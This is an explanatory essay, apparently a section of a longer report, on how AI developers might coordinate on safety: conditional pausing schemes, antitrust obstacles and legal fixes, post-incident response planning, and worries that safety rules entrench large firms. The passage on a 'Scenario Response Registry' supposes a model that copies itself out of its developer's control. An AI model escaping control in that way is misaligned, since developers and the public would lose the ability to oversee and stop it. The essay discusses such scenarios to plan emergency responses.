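Suppose one company finds that its new model can plan attacks on power grids. Without the third step, if it paused, it would lose customers to rivals that had tested less carefully but whose models might be just as dangerous. In an earlier example, a developer that delayed lost 2.5 if everyone waited, plus 1 for each rival that didn't. With nine rivals, a developer that paused alone would lose 11.5. The scheme would reduce that loss to 2.5, so developers would have less reason to avoid testing or hide a bad result.

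However, the scheme places a heavy burden on the other nine, who each have to stop because somebody else's model failed. A developer far behind might welcome this, since it has no similar model to pause and can use the time to catch up, but one level with the leader might insist that its own model isn't similar. Much would therefore depend on who decides which models count as similar and which tests count as failures.

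Alaga and Schuett offer four versions of the scheme. The table adds Felstead's view of the risk that each would break American competition law.

| Version | How it works | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract with one another | High, because it could be illegal per se |
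| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tells them when to pause | Uncertain but easier to defend |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation makes them pause | None, because they are obeying the law |

The voluntary version is the safest legally but, according to the theory, the least likely to work. It leaves each developer free to decide, after a rival's model has failed, whether to pause or take the rival's customers.

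METR could perhaps become a mutual auditor, since its staff now assess both Anthropic and OpenAI. But neither company is known to have agreed to pause because of what METR finds at the other. Anthropic also bars the METR team in its offices from sharing what it learns with METR colleagues on other projects. This rule protects Anthropic's secrets, but it would have to change before METR could use a failed test at one company to trigger a pause at another.

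### Changing the law

Felstead suggests several ways to make cooperation on safety less risky.

The quickest option would be new guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on when competitors may work together. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal, and the agencies have since opened a public inquiry into the subject. In new guidelines, the agencies could say when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a "business review" of a particular plan before carrying it out.

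Congress could go further by amending either of two existing laws. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act places joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses. It doesn't protect agreements that restrict output, so Felstead would add a narrow exception for time-limited pauses that respond to a demonstrated danger, with outside review. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange warnings about cyber threats without breaking competition law, and Congress could extend it to other dangers from advanced AI. That would help the forum's members share more, but it wouldn't reduce the legal risk of agreeing to a pause.

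The simplest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified danger levels. Companies that obeyed it wouldn't be conspiring with one another, and none could free ride by staying out. Felstead thinks it is also the least likely in the near future. Under the theory so far, it is the only one of these changes that would do much about harm to the public, because the others make it legal for developers to cooperate but don't give them a reason to.

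### When prevention fails

Most of these agreements concern what companies do before an accident. Mengesha argues that developers also need to agree on what they will do afterwards. Even very reliable safeguards sometimes fail. If each of a hundred independent dangers has a 99% chance of being stopped, there is still a 63% chance that at least one will get through.

Mengesha thinks companies spend too little on preparing for this because the benefits are spread over many people while the costs fall on a few. Suppose an emergency team would cost a developer 3 units a year and save each of a hundred organisations 0.1 units. The team would save 10 units in total, but no single organisation would pay for it, and the developer would receive none of the saving. Companies also prefer vague plans, because a published rule about when they will shut a system down gives them less room to bargain with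 regulators and competitors.

Uncertainty also makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change in which players have to contribute enough to avoid a disaster. When they don't know how much is enough, cooperation tends to collapse, even among people who would prefer to cooperate. AI developers don't know at what point their systems become catastrophic, and they know little about how their rivals would respond to a warning.

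Other fields set reporting rules in advance. The International Health Regulations, for example, require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, so nobody has to negotiate over whom to tell during an epidemic. A similar arrangement could have helped OpenAI when it reported the Medicare breach to an address meant for tips from the public.

Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry" run by a public authority. The authority would describe possible emergencies, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but can't yet improve itself. Developers, cloud-computing companies, government agencies and operators of essential services would each file a plan saying what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then look for gaps, such as two companies each relying on the other to cut off the model's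 computing power.

A company can easily write a plan like this, and even more easily ignore it. Mengesha would therefore reward good plans, for instance with lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and might require companies to post a bond. The bond would have to be larger than the cost of acting. If shutting down a system would cost a company 5, it would rather lose a bond of 4 than shut the system down. But a bond that large brings back some of the cost that makes companies reluctant. Mengesha thinks openness alone could still improve coordination considerably, even if it doesn't remove the incentive to free ride.

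The registry would help outsiders more than most existing agreements do, because hospitals and power companies would know whom to call in an emergency, but it would not make a developer less likely to cause one.

### Do safety agreements protect the largest companies?

Critics of these agreements worry that the companies are writing rules for themselves. The CNBC report compares this to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. Large developers might also write rules that they can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't.

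Suppose the accord's signatories agree on a standard that costs each developer 2 a year for auditors and internal controls. That is 2% of income for a company that earns 100, but two-thirds for one that earns 3. If the standard keeps the small company out of the market, and its absence is worth 5 to the large company, the large company gains 3 after paying for compliance, whether or not the standard makes anyone safer.

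This is mostly a danger for the future. The accord binds only the companies that signed it, so a newcomer doesn't have to pay for any of its controls. But the accord leaves open the possibility that governments will turn the signatories' standards into law. If they do, companies that didn't help write the standards will have to follow them.

Felstead wants the law to allow more cooperation, but he takes the objection seriously. The AI industry is already concentrated at several levels, from chip-making to models, although some people dispute how serious this is. He argues for narrow, conditional permission, so that developers can't use a safety agreement to hide ordinary collusion.

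But careless newcomers can also be a real danger. An earlier example showed how a few of them could make restraint too expensive for ten established companies, and one published model can undo the benefit of everyone else's caution. The established companies therefore have a good safety reason for wanting rules that bind newcomers, as well as a selfish one, and they will cite safety in public.

The content of a rule can help show whether the companies supporting it are protecting the public or themselves. A requirement to test any model above a certain level of capability falls mainly on the companies that build the most powerful systems, while a licence fee that every developer must pay falls hardest on the smallest. A pause would also burden the leading companies most, since they have the most to sell, so it would be hard to accuse them of using it to protect themselves unless they raised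 their prices during the delay.
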